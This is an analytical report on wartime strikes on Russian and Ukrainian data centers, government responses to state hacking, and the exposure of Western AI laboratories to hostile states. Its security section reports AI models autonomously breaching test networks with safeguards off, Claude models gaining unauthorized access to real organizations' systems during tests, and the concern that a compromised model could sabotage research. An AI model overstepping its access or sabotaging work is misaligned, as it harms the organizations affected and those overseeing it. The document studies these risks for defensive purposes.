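| Date in October 2026 | Site | What it housed | Reported damage |
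|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Cloud services and two AI supercomputers | Operations completely halted |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Cloud services | Part of the infrastructure disabled |
| 11 and 16 | Yandex, Vladimir | Cloud services and one AI supercomputer | Completely shut down after the first strike |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | A data center and AI hub | Not disclosed |
| 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Servers for the social network | Not disclosed |

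Ukraine responded to attacks on its data centers by attacking Russian ones, but the facilities were rather different. At least two of the damaged Kyiv data centers were in office buildings, and their loss mostly affected internet access, websites and television. The Yandex sites that Ukraine attacked ran a national cloud platform and trained AI models. Because the term "data center" covers such different facilities, a state can retaliate in kind and still cause a different sort of harm from the one it suffered.

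Retaliation was probably not Ukraine's only motive either. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes the attacks as part of a months-long campaign against infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses depend on. Ukraine had already hit oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses, so it might eventually have attacked Yandex even if Russia had not struck Kyiv's data centers. But the timing and Zelensky's threat suggest that the Russian strikes at least led Ukraine to attack sooner.

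The attack on Sberbank's data center is the hardest to explain as retaliation in kind. The data center was still under construction, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026). Wrecking an unfinished building interrupts few services, if any, but it can delay the work the owner planned to do there.

### What did Ukraine damage?

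The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, according to Antoniuk. That is a large loss for one company in four days, but roughly a ninth of the capacity of the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's November ranking.

All three of the supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models were at the sites that Ukraine hit. Yandex has not said whether any of them was damaged. The shutdowns don't prove that the chips were damaged, because a data center can also shut down when it loses power or cooling. But drones can ruin chips without hitting them. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that fire suppression systems at Amazon's sites in the Gulf caused water damage on top of the damage from the strikes. There was also a fire at Sasovo.

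If the supercomputers are broken, Yandex will have trouble replacing them because they run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily buy under export restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore expects the strikes to set Russian AI back. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society, an activist group, told the Associated Press that the attacks "effectively" put Russia far behind in the AI race (ABC News, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, 2026).

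Russia was already far behind in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that the country trails the United States and China by as much as three to five years, and expects the strikes to make almost no difference to the global race. Russian AI developers were also short of chips and electricity before October, as The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) points out. Until Yandex discloses what happened to its supercomputers, outsiders can't tell how much of Russia's delay Ukraine's strikes caused.

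The damage to everyday services is much better documented. On October 8 traffic on Yandex's network fell to around 70% of normal, though its search engine and taxis kept working. By the end of that weekend users were having trouble booking taxis, ordering food, reading email and making payments. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but the company has not said how many lost service. The disruption also affected retailers, an online psychotherapy service and the Russian segment of TikTok, and reportedly forced some arbitration courts to cancel or postpone sessions.

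For most people the disruption was a nuisance. The Moscow Times' *From Banking to Taxis, Ukraine’s Data Center Strikes Disrupt Everyday Life* (2026) quotes a Moscow journalist who could not log into Yandex Pay but was still paying for a Yandex music subscription that didn't work. The journalist used another bank's card instead.

According to the Associated Press, Yandex had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers. After the Sasovo strike it moved work to its other sites, but Ukraine hit two of those within three days. Amazon had a similar problem in March, when Iranian drones hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates.

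Most of the experts the Associated Press cited thought repairs would take months, if not years. Yandex said it was "very difficult" to give a timeline.

### How Russia adapted

Yandex advised its cloud customers not to rely only on switching between its own sites. It also made agreements with three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to help customers move. Soon afterward, a data center belonging to VK, which owns VKontakte and VK Cloud, was hit. It isn't clear whether that site was hosting any of Yandex's former customers, but moving to a rival in the same country offers limited protection when the attacker is willing to hit the rival too.

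On October 10 Yandex changed its terms of service so that it would not be liable for failures caused by drone strikes and other attacks. Customers who lose business in the next outage may therefore have to bear the cost themselves.

In October Russia's Digital Development Ministry proposed building data centers underground, hiding them from aerial detection and equipping them with drone defenses. Building underground would take years and do little to protect the large sites already above ground. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that Russia doesn't have enough air defenses to cover such a large country.

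On November 2, President Vladimir Putin chose a faster measure, signing a decree that orders data centers, including privately owned ones, to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state's IT systems. Hyatt reports that a new government commission can claim this capacity, which the owners must then provide within 24 hours. The decree should help ministries stay online after another strike, but it creates no new capacity.

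Private companies may end up with less cloud capacity. Nearly 90% of Russia's available cloud resources were occupied in November, according to figures from the newspaper Kommersant cited by the Kyiv Independent. The percentage given for the government's reserve may not measure exactly the same thing, but if it is close, the reserve would take up almost all the remaining capacity. An AI developer looking for somewhere to resume its training would compete with Yandex's displaced customers for the same space.

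Some Russian companies have looked abroad instead, especially to Kazakhstan. The Kyiv Independent reports that a few have begun to move their services there, while others only want a place for backups. Storing data abroad conflicts with Russia's policy of digital sovereignty, which requires companies to keep it in Russia. Reiners thinks that policy has made the country's infrastructure easier to take down.

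Ukraine was better prepared for data loss because it had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries. After the September strikes, Ukrainian organizations also moved backups to clouds run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and officials said they were putting some equipment underground. But copies abroad can't reconnect a household in Kyiv whose provider has lost its equipment.

### Did the strikes stop?

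Russia's strikes continued. On October 19, the day after the attack on VKontakte's servers, a ballistic missile damaged a Datagroup data center beyond repair, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). The company again switched to its backup sites. A day later, damage at GigaCenter, which Российская газета's *Крупнейший на Украине дата-центр сообщил о повреждениях и сбоях в работе* (2026) calls the largest data center in Ukraine, disrupted its customers' equipment.

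The campaign continued in November. Аргументы и Факты's *ВС РФ поразили серверные помещения ЦОД и объекты НПЗ на Украине* (2026), a Russian report of November 22, said that drones had struck MKM Telecom's server rooms, as well as electrical substations and an oil refinery. Overnight into December 2, Russia hit a data center in the city of Dnipro. The Defense Ministry said that Ukraine's army had used it to process intelligence and satellite images, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). The ministry had given essentially the same reason in September, and with it did not need to present the strike as revenge for Yandex.

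The available counts don't clearly show whether the strikes became more or less frequent. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counted five in October, half of InternetUA's figure for September. But Sputnik is Russian state media and relied on the Defense Ministry's announcements, while InternetUA is Ukrainian and included sites that Russia never named. Even if the strikes did decline, Russia may have had fewer targets, because by October several of Kyiv's data centers no longer worked and their customers had moved elsewhere.

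Ukraine may have paused its strikes on data centers. Hyatt wrote in early November that Ukraine "has continued to target" Russian data centers, but the latest strike the article dates is the second one on Vladimir, on October 16. The Kyiv Independent's summary a week later places all the Ukrainian strikes between October 8 and 18. Neither report explains the apparent pause. Ukraine may have run out of easy targets or decided to use its drones on refineries instead.

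Russia had little reason to expect that sparing data centers would do much to reduce Ukraine's attacks. The two countries had been bombing each other's energy infrastructure for a long time, and Ukraine would probably have kept attacking refineries and warehouses whether or not Russia struck its internet providers. Two states at peace would have far more to lose from the first strike on a data center, so this exchange is limited evidence about deterrence between them.

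## How do governments usually answer a state attack on a private company?

In peacetime, governments have usually answered state attacks on companies with accusations, criminal charges and sanctions. Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers, but they were already at war. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), the last four American administrations all used sanctions and indictments in response to cyberattacks. The United States has by far the longest public record of such responses, so most of the evidence about how well they work is American.

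### How each tool works

Public attribution is usually the fastest response. Intelligence agencies decide privately who was responsible, and political leaders then choose whether to announce it, without having to prove it in court. The company may welcome the announcement. As *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) points out, blaming a foreign state helps a company avoid hard questions about its own security.

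An indictment accuses named people. American prosecutors must show a grand jury probable cause and be ready to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt at a public trial. Much of what spies collect is inadmissible or too sensitive to reveal, so the government may be confident about who is responsible but unable to prosecute. Prosecutors must also choose whether to keep an indictment sealed for now, in the hope of an arrest, or publish it to embarrass the other government.

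Prosecutors can also charge hackers without accusing a foreign government. In November 2017, US prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company, with stealing trade secrets. Hinck and Maurer note that the charges did not mention the Chinese state, although security researchers had linked Boyusec to China's intelligence service. China could deny involvement, and Boyusec disbanded a month later.

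An asset freeze blocks access to whatever a person or organization owns in the United States and forbids Americans to do business with them. A travel ban keeps them out of the country. Neither requires a trial, and the government gives no warning, because a target who was warned could move the money first.

President Obama signed two quite different sanctions orders within three months. One of them, *Executive Order 13687* (White House, 2015), followed the attack on Sony and covers any agency or official of North Korea's government or ruling party, whether or not they were involved in the attack. It also cites North Korea's human rights abuses and its violations of UN resolutions. The first sanctions list contained ten people and three organizations (Miller, 2015, *U.S. sanctions North Korea over Sony hack*). Two of the organizations were trading corporations (Sillers, 2015, *Obama imposes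 new sanctions on North Korea in response to cyberattacks*).

The White House's *Executive Order 13694* (April 2015) covers hackers anywhere in the world who seriously threaten American security or the economy by, among other things, harming critical infrastructure, disrupting a network or stealing trade secrets. As Obama signed it, the order would easily cover an attack that knocked out an AI data center. It less obviously covers a quietly corrupted training run, since the network keeps running and nobody steals anything. Officials could still argue that the hackers had harmed computers supporting critical infrastructure, because the Congressional Research Service counts data centers as part of one of the protected sectors.

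The April order also covers foreign companies that knowingly use trade secrets stolen by hackers. A president could probably use it against an AI company in state B that ran a model on stolen weights. It would be much harder to use against a company that only benefited because B's hackers had ruined a rival's training run.

Officials can seize a website by asking a court for a warrant to take over its address. In March 2026 the Justice Department seized four addresses that it said Iran's intelligence ministry controlled. Handala had used one of them to claim an attack, evidently the one on Stryker. The department announced no charges. Seizing an address removes a platform for threats and boasts, but a group can cheaply register another address.

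Expelling diplomats punishes a government without requiring anyone to identify the hackers. Albania used its most severe diplomatic penalty in September 2022, when it broke off relations with Iran over a cyberattack on Albanian government systems and gave the embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. The Justice Department says that Iranian intelligence officers used another of the four addresses to claim thefts from Albanian government bodies, first on about July 15 and again on about September 9, two days after Albania broke off relations.

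Governments rarely acknowledge covert cyber operations, but one that became public targeted a nominally private company. On the day of the 2018 US midterm elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian business that ran social media propaganda. President Trump later confirmed that he had authorized an operation against it. The operation seems to have caused a brief outage at one office, which is far less damage than wrecking a data center would cause.

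### The record since 2014

The United States first charged known state actors with hacking in May 2014, in a case of espionage rather than sabotage. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage* accused five officers of breaking into five companies and a labor union, mostly to steal designs and emails useful to Chinese competitors. China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*).

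In March 2016, the United States announced charges against seven Iranians over the attacks on American banks. Hinck and Maurer say the charges were largely a response to the banks' demands for public action. All seven men lived in Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

In the Sony case, prosecutors announced charges against Park Jin Hyok in September 2018, and the Treasury sanctioned him and his employer the same day, according to the Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The Justice Department's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks* (2021) added two more defendants and described all three men as members of military intelligence.

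NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, did much more damage to private companies. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, from October 2020, says that three of the victims, a Pennsylvania hospital group, a FedEx subsidiary and an American drug maker, together lost nearly $1 billion. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and Washington added sanctions in March.

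The European Union created its own cyber sanctions in 2019 and first used them in July 2020, when it froze the assets of six people and three organizations and banned the six from traveling to the EU. The sanctions were a response to NotPetya, the North Korean malware WannaCry and a Chinese spying campaign against companies that manage other businesses' computer systems. They came three years after NotPetya. EU governments must agree unanimously on each listing, which makes quick action difficult.

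The delays below run from the start of each attack.

| Attack | First formal response | Delay | Delay before charges | People charged | Known trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese thefts from American companies, 2006–2014 | Charges | Up to 8 years | Up to 8 years | 5 | None |
| American banks, 2011–2013 | Charges | 4 years, 3 months | 4 years, 3 months | 7 | None |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | FBI names North Korea | 25 days | 3 years, 9 months | 3 | None |
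| NotPetya, 2017 | US and Britain name Russia | Nearly 8 months | 3 years, 4 months | 6 | None |
| Albanian government, 2022 | Albania cuts ties with Iran | 54 days | No known charges | 0 | None |
| Stryker, 2026 | Seizure of four web addresses | 8 days | None announced with the seizure | 0 | None |

Governments can accuse someone, impose sanctions or take over a website within days or weeks, but criminal charges take years.

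Some victims never get charges at all. Las Vegas Sands had to wait a year for a senior official to blame Iran publicly, and it does not appear among the 24 American cases against state-linked hackers that Hinck and Maurer list for 2013 to 2019. They warn that once charges become routine, a government that doesn't bring any may seem to be tolerating the attack. (The Internet Governance Project's *Are Indictments in Absentia an Effective Deterrent for Cyber Attacks* (2019) counted only 14 indictments of state-backed hackers since 2014. Hinck and Maurer also included propaganda campaigns and cases where they merely suspected a state's involvement.)

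### Who ends up in court?

Of the 93 people named in Hinck and Maurer's 24 cases, the authorities had arrested about 6%. Most of those arrested were hired hackers or accomplices who lived or traveled outside the state they worked for. Canada arrested Karim Baratov, who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo accounts, and an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison. In the 2021 North Korean case, a Canadian-American who had laundered money for the hackers agreed to plead guilty.

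Intelligence officers occasionally get caught. In 2018 Belgium extradited Yanjun Xu, a Chinese officer who had tried to steal aviation secrets, though not by hacking, to the United States, where a jury convicted him in 2021. In the spring of 2018 the Netherlands caught four Russian officers who had come to spy on the international chemical weapons watchdog, but only expelled them. Hinck and Maurer think this was probably because the officers carried diplomatic passports and the United States had no sealed charges ready.

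Governments also sometimes free the hackers they catch. Turkey arrested Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian who had hacked an engineering company in Vermont. He pleaded guilty in the United States, and President Obama then gave him a conditional pardon as part of the diplomacy around the Iran nuclear deal.

### The case that these tools work

The main success was with China in 2014 and 2015. Weeks after the United States charged the five officers, Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers steal data about American aircraft. Chinese officials reportedly took his arrest even more seriously than the indictment. Washington also began preparing sanctions. In September 2015 Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, and security firms then reported a large drop in such thefts.

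Charges also seem to disrupt particular hacking groups. According to CyberScoop, Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told a conference that the digital infrastructure of three Chinese groups essentially disappeared after the United States charged some of their members. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by graduate students, reached a similar conclusion about two of them. One was APT1, the military unit to which the five officers belonged. Its activity took 153 days to return to normal after the security firm Mandiant published a detailed report on its methods in February 2013, but researchers saw no more recognizable activity after the indictment in May 2014.

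Supporters also value charges as a way to set standards. The legal essay *Attribution by Indictment* describes such charges as using one country's criminal law to define and enforce norms for state behavior online. Twelve American allies issued statements condemning China in December 2018, when prosecutors charged two men over the campaign against companies that manage other businesses' computer systems. The detailed indictment probably made this easier, since the allies did not have to rely on secret evidence.

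The responses to charges and sanctions have also been mild. China suspended talks, and Russia blacklisted some Justice Department officials after the United States had a Russian hacker brought from the Maldives. Nobody retaliated with force. But governments choose charges and sanctions in disputes that neither side wants to turn into a war, so the lack of violence doesn't prove that these measures prevented it.

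### The case that they don't

The Columbia study examined seven state hacking groups and one criminal gang. Exposure generally failed to stop them, and APT1 and another Chinese group were the only exceptions, though it often caused at least short-term trouble. The students concluded that exposure did too little harm to change most attackers' decisions, and that it might even push hackers to become more resilient. They had only public reports and interviews, so they could not see what the groups were doing between exposures.

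For the same reason, APT1's disappearance is weaker evidence than it looks. A group whose tools and internet addresses are public has good reason to abandon them, and its members may carry on elsewhere with new ones. China's overall record suggests that something like this happened. Hinck and Maurer report that by early 2018 researchers were again seeing more Chinese theft of trade secrets, and that some thought the work had moved from the army to the intelligence ministry. A study that tracks only one hacking group can therefore record a success even when the targeted companies see no improvement.

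North Korea and Russia changed even less. According to the 2021 indictment, the North Koreans kept creating malicious cryptocurrency apps until at least September 2020, two years after the charges against Park. They allegedly tried to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion, while prosecutors had obtained warrants to recover about $1.9 million for a company in New York. Anatoliy Kovalev, one of the six Russian officers charged in 2020, had already been charged in July 2018 over American election hacking. The conspiracy in the 2020 case allegedly continued until at least October 2019.

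Publicity sometimes makes things worse. Russia responded to investigations of its athletes' doping and of a nerve agent attack in Britain by hacking the investigators. Hinck and Maurer treat this as evidence that public shaming pressured Russia to act, although not in the way its critics had hoped.

Nobody can count the attacks that fear of prosecution prevented, so these studies may underestimate deterrence. But most of the hackers in the case files carried on, so those who were deterred would have to be other people. Charges and exposure can disrupt a group for months. There is much less evidence that they change a government's policy, and even in China's case they worked alongside the threat of sanctions and the effect lasted about two years. Machtiger (2022) proposes a more nuanced test for deciding when to indict, which makes sense if the results depend so much on the country.

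### Would an attack on a leading AI company be different?

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House released on March 6, 2026, promises that the administration's responses will not be confined to cyberspace and cites the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites as a warning to others. It also promises to protect data centers and AI models. Neither the strategy nor the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says what would happen to a state that sabotaged one, although the Action Plan proposed a center where AI companies and the government could share information about threats.

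An early test came on March 11, when Handala claimed responsibility for the attack on Stryker. The United States publicly responded eight days later by seizing four web addresses. It was already bombing Iran, so an airstrike or covert operation might also have been partly a response. The first American response to Chinese copying of AI models in September was also familiar: a joint accusation by three agencies.

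In the most novel part of the strategy, the White House wants to give companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks." The Congressional Research Service reads this as a suggestion that companies will take on hackers directly, and lists unanswered questions, such as who would approve the targets and who would be liable for mistakes. An AI laboratory could then respond to sabotage itself. State B would have trouble knowing whether the laboratory or the American government was behind the counterattack, and might treat the laboratory as part of the American military either way.

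A leading AI company would probably get a faster response than most victims. The banks got their indictment by pressing for it, and AI companies have at least as much influence in Washington. But the usual tools are poorly suited to this kind of loss. If B's hackers ruined a training run today and prosecutors took as long as they did in the Sony and NotPetya cases, the charges would come in 2030, several generations of AI models later.

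Charging B's officers or freezing the assets of a few of them wouldn't slow down B's AI work either, so b in the lead sum would be zero. Sanctions on B's AI companies or a ban on selling them chips could cause some delay, and large-scale economic measures have a precedent. In 2018 the United States cited Chinese economic espionage to justify the first tariffs of a trade war that soon covered goods worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that badly wanted its lead back would probably try measures like these before it considered attacking a data center.

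### What if the company's own government struck first?

If the United States secretly sabotaged a Chinese AI project and China answered by attacking an American laboratory, Washington could still accuse, charge and sanction the hackers. It did much the same after Iranian attacks on American banks, which the NSA privately described as retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear program. The Justice Department's announcement of charges against seven Iranians does not mention Stuxnet, the malware used against that program, and the attorney general at the time said the United States would not allow anyone to "sabotage American financial institutions."

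Bringing charges was easier because the United States had never officially admitted to Stuxnet and because none of the defendants was likely to appear in court. A defendant who did stand trial could ask for evidence about the earlier American attack, and prosecutors might drop the case to avoid handing it over. Allies would also have less reason to join in condemning an attack. The twelve that condemned China in 2018 were accusing it of breaking a promise, and they would find it awkward to defend a rule that the United States had itself just broken.

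China could use the same tools against Americans. Hinck and Maurer wrote in 2020 that no American adversary had yet charged US officials over hacking. In April 2025, however, police in the Chinese city of Harbin issued wanted notices for three people they described as NSA operatives, whom they accused of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. Like the five Chinese officers, the three are unlikely to appear in the other country's courts.

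## How exposed are Western AI laboratories and data centers to a hostile state?

The leading Western AI companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. A hostile state could reach them through their networks, suppliers, staff or physical sites. Data centers in the United States are far safer from missiles and drones than those in the Gulf, though they are just as conspicuous and no easier to replace.

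### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of AI companies' security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop from stealing its model weights.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop |
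|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the opponent that SL5 is meant to withstand as equivalent to 1,000 specialists who work for years with up to $1 billion and whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The draft standard comes from a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. To do so, companies would have to start preparing now, because secure buildings and suitable chips take years to plan.

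A state that feared losing a decisive AI race would probably make sabotaging its rival a top priority. The company in state A would then need something like SL5 security, and SL3 would not be enough.

### Which level have the companies reached?

AI companies say little about how exposed they are. In 2025 Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2. OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced its security risks but did not specify which attackers it could stop. Anthropic adopted stricter security for its most capable model in May 2025, just after narrowing the standard so that it no longer covered some insiders.

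Outsiders' estimates of AI companies' security differ. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after several incidents at Anthropic in 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The companies publish too little for anyone to tell whether their security improved or the second estimate is more generous. Neither estimate suggests that the companies could stop a capable state.

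*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that no company can reach SL5 alone, partly because it requires isolated facilities at secure locations. Thiergart and colleagues are less sure, and list as an open question whether private firms may need the government's help to vet staff well enough. Senior security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to their draft, which suggests the companies take the problem seriously, though the officials don't necessarily endorse all of it.

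### How good are AI models at breaking into networks?

RAND assumes in its levels that a stronger attacker has more skilled people and more money, but AI may let a small group do what used to take a large one.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder networks. On December 1 its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one, Zero Energy, without human help. The institute had not planted a way into this network, so the models had to find their own.

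GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Successful runs had a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

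The conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A hostile state would have to get around the safeguards, steal such a model or build its own, and would face defenders who could respond.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, gives some idea of how much defenders might help. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks but only 52% in avoiding detection, one point above GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

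This is slightly at odds with OpenAI's own view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold, which the AI Security Institute says its results support. One way for a model to meet OpenAI's threshold is to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The difference may come partly from what each evaluator means by "hardened." Zero Energy followed many good security practices, but presumably not every practice that a company would use to protect its most valuable model.

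Being bad at evading detection should hinder a thief more than a saboteur. A thief has to stay hidden until the weights are copied, while a saboteur who wrecks a training cluster may not care about being discovered afterward. But a saboteur who wants to corrupt a model quietly has to stay hidden even longer than a thief.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems during tests. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that in November 2025 Anthropic accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of using its coding tool against about 30 organizations.

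### Getting in through a supplier

The agents in Chowdhary's title belonged to Cathedral, a security startup only months old. In October 2026, Cathedral disclosed that they had entered some of Anthropic's business systems through sales, personnel and IT software supplied by other companies. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they did not reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

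The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says it detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and cut off the agents' access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all of its testing. Anthropic told the Washington Post that it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the same flaws, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

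The incident is weak evidence about whether the weights were safe. If Cathedral did hold back, its agents might have been able to go further than they did. But a company can separate its sales software from its training systems, and nothing published suggests that the agents could have altered a model.

The information they reached could still help a hostile state. Meeting transcripts might reveal which project matters most to the company and when it is due to finish, and salary records might help a recruiter choose whom to approach. Anthropic's monitoring is only partly reassuring, because a foreign intelligence service would probably try harder to stay hidden than a startup planning to publish its results.

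Attackers can also get in through a supplier's staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in which unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The breach happened in April 2026, on the day Anthropic released the model to a limited group. The users could apparently run the model, but running it on its owner's computers is very different from taking or changing its weights.

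None of this is unique to AI companies. Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva.

AI companies also depend on specialized chips and enormous amounts of training data, which most businesses don't need. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an attacker could tamper with hardware before it arrives or plant harmful material in data that the company later collects. They propose that companies inspect components and isolate outside data until software and people have checked it. But they concede that even the best available screening is not enough to stop sophisticated attackers, so a company could follow the draft and still train on poisoned data.

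### The employee with a recorder

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI had found a hidden recorder on September 30 and concluded that the engineer had planted it a few days earlier. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

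The complaint does not say why the engineer wanted the recordings, so this is not a known case of foreign espionage.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that some of the methods behind better AI systems can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A recording of a meeting could therefore be valuable even if it contained no code. Such methods are harder to protect than a file of weights because researchers have to discuss them with one another.

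For sabotage, insiders may be the most worrying of the four routes. The ByteDance intern who interfered with model training in 2024 had legitimate access and a grievance. A state could offer such a person money or threaten their relatives back home.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting and monitoring, with the strictest for people who handle the most sensitive models. Critical operations on those models would need approval from two people, so that one disloyal employee could not act alone. But stricter vetting slows hiring, and close monitoring could drive researchers to competitors.

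The draft also counts a company's own AI models as possible insiders, since a compromised model might sabotage the research it was helping with. The draft does not yet include protections specific to that threat.

### Large buildings in known places

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, data centers are especially vulnerable because of their size, fixed locations and integrated systems. Data centers have averaged about 100,000 square feet, and those that train frontier models can be much larger. Their owners can't move them to safety the way the United States moved B-1 bombers out of Britain in October.

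Replacing the largest AI data center now in operation would cost roughly $30 billion at the typical price Epoch AI gives. The owner would also have to compete with every other AI company for chips.

A gigawatt site also needs substations and very large transformers. Manufacturers build many of these transformers to order, and American buyers in recent years have often waited two years or more for one. Damage to electrical equipment could therefore keep a site closed long after builders had repaired the building itself. Generating power on site reduces dependence on the grid but gives the owner more equipment to protect.

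How much this would delay an AI project depends on what else the company owns. A company that loses one of five similar sites loses a fifth of its capacity and can move its most important work to the other four. A company that loses its only site large enough for the training run has to stop the run until it can assemble another cluster. In the earlier calculation of the lead, the second company's delay could be several times as long as the first's, even though each lost a similar building.

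### What do distance and air defenses change?

Wartime attacks on data centers are no longer rare. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by October 17. The trend is clearest in the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine, where the attackers were close enough to send drones.

Distance protects sites in the United States well against drone attacks like Iran's on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf, because those drones could not have crossed the Atlantic. Russia or China could reach the American mainland with long-range missiles, bombers or submarines, but Washington might mistake such an attack for the start of a nuclear war. A state retaliating for a sabotaged training run would have to be extremely reckless to take that risk.

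Air defenses help much less than distance does. The Gulf states had them when the war began, and some Iranian drones still got through. The United States has had little reason to defend commercial buildings from air attack, and covering all its large data centers would take a great many air defense systems. It might protect a few essential sites, though this would reveal to rivals which ones mattered.

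A state could also send people instead of drones, which would make distance less of an obstacle. European governments have blamed Russia and its proxies for suspected sabotage of data infrastructure, including undersea cables. On October 18 someone reportedly tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, amid claims that Russia had commissioned the attack. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for the satellite internet service Starlink. The case is limited evidence about threats to AI, but a government can commission arson without using missiles and can deny it more easily than a missile strike.

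Distance protects Western companies less when they build data centers abroad. American firms are helping to build Stargate UAE within reach of Iranian weapons, and a data center in eastern Europe is much closer to Russia than one in Texas.

### Protecting a project from sabotage

RAND's levels measure protection against theft, and some of the best defenses against theft do little to prevent sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the only link out carried one megabyte a second, copying the model would take about 23 days, and the defenders would have a good chance of noticing. But a saboteur doesn't need to copy the weights out, so the limit would hardly hinder an attack.

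Integrity checks address sabotage directly. A company can calculate a short fingerprint of a file, store it separately and calculate it again later. If anyone has changed even one number in the file, the two fingerprints won't match.

This works well for finished weights and approved data and code. It can't show that a training run is going wrong, because there is no correct version of the unfinished model to compare it with. The company could repeat part of the calculation on other machines, but malware that spreads through a facility, as fast16 did, could corrupt both results in the same way.

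Backups let a company return to a copy from before the sabotage, but every extra copy is another one to steal. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, predicts that companies will increasingly keep weights only inside data centers and off researchers' own computers. That should make theft harder, but it also leaves fewer copies elsewhere if an attacker destroys the data centers.

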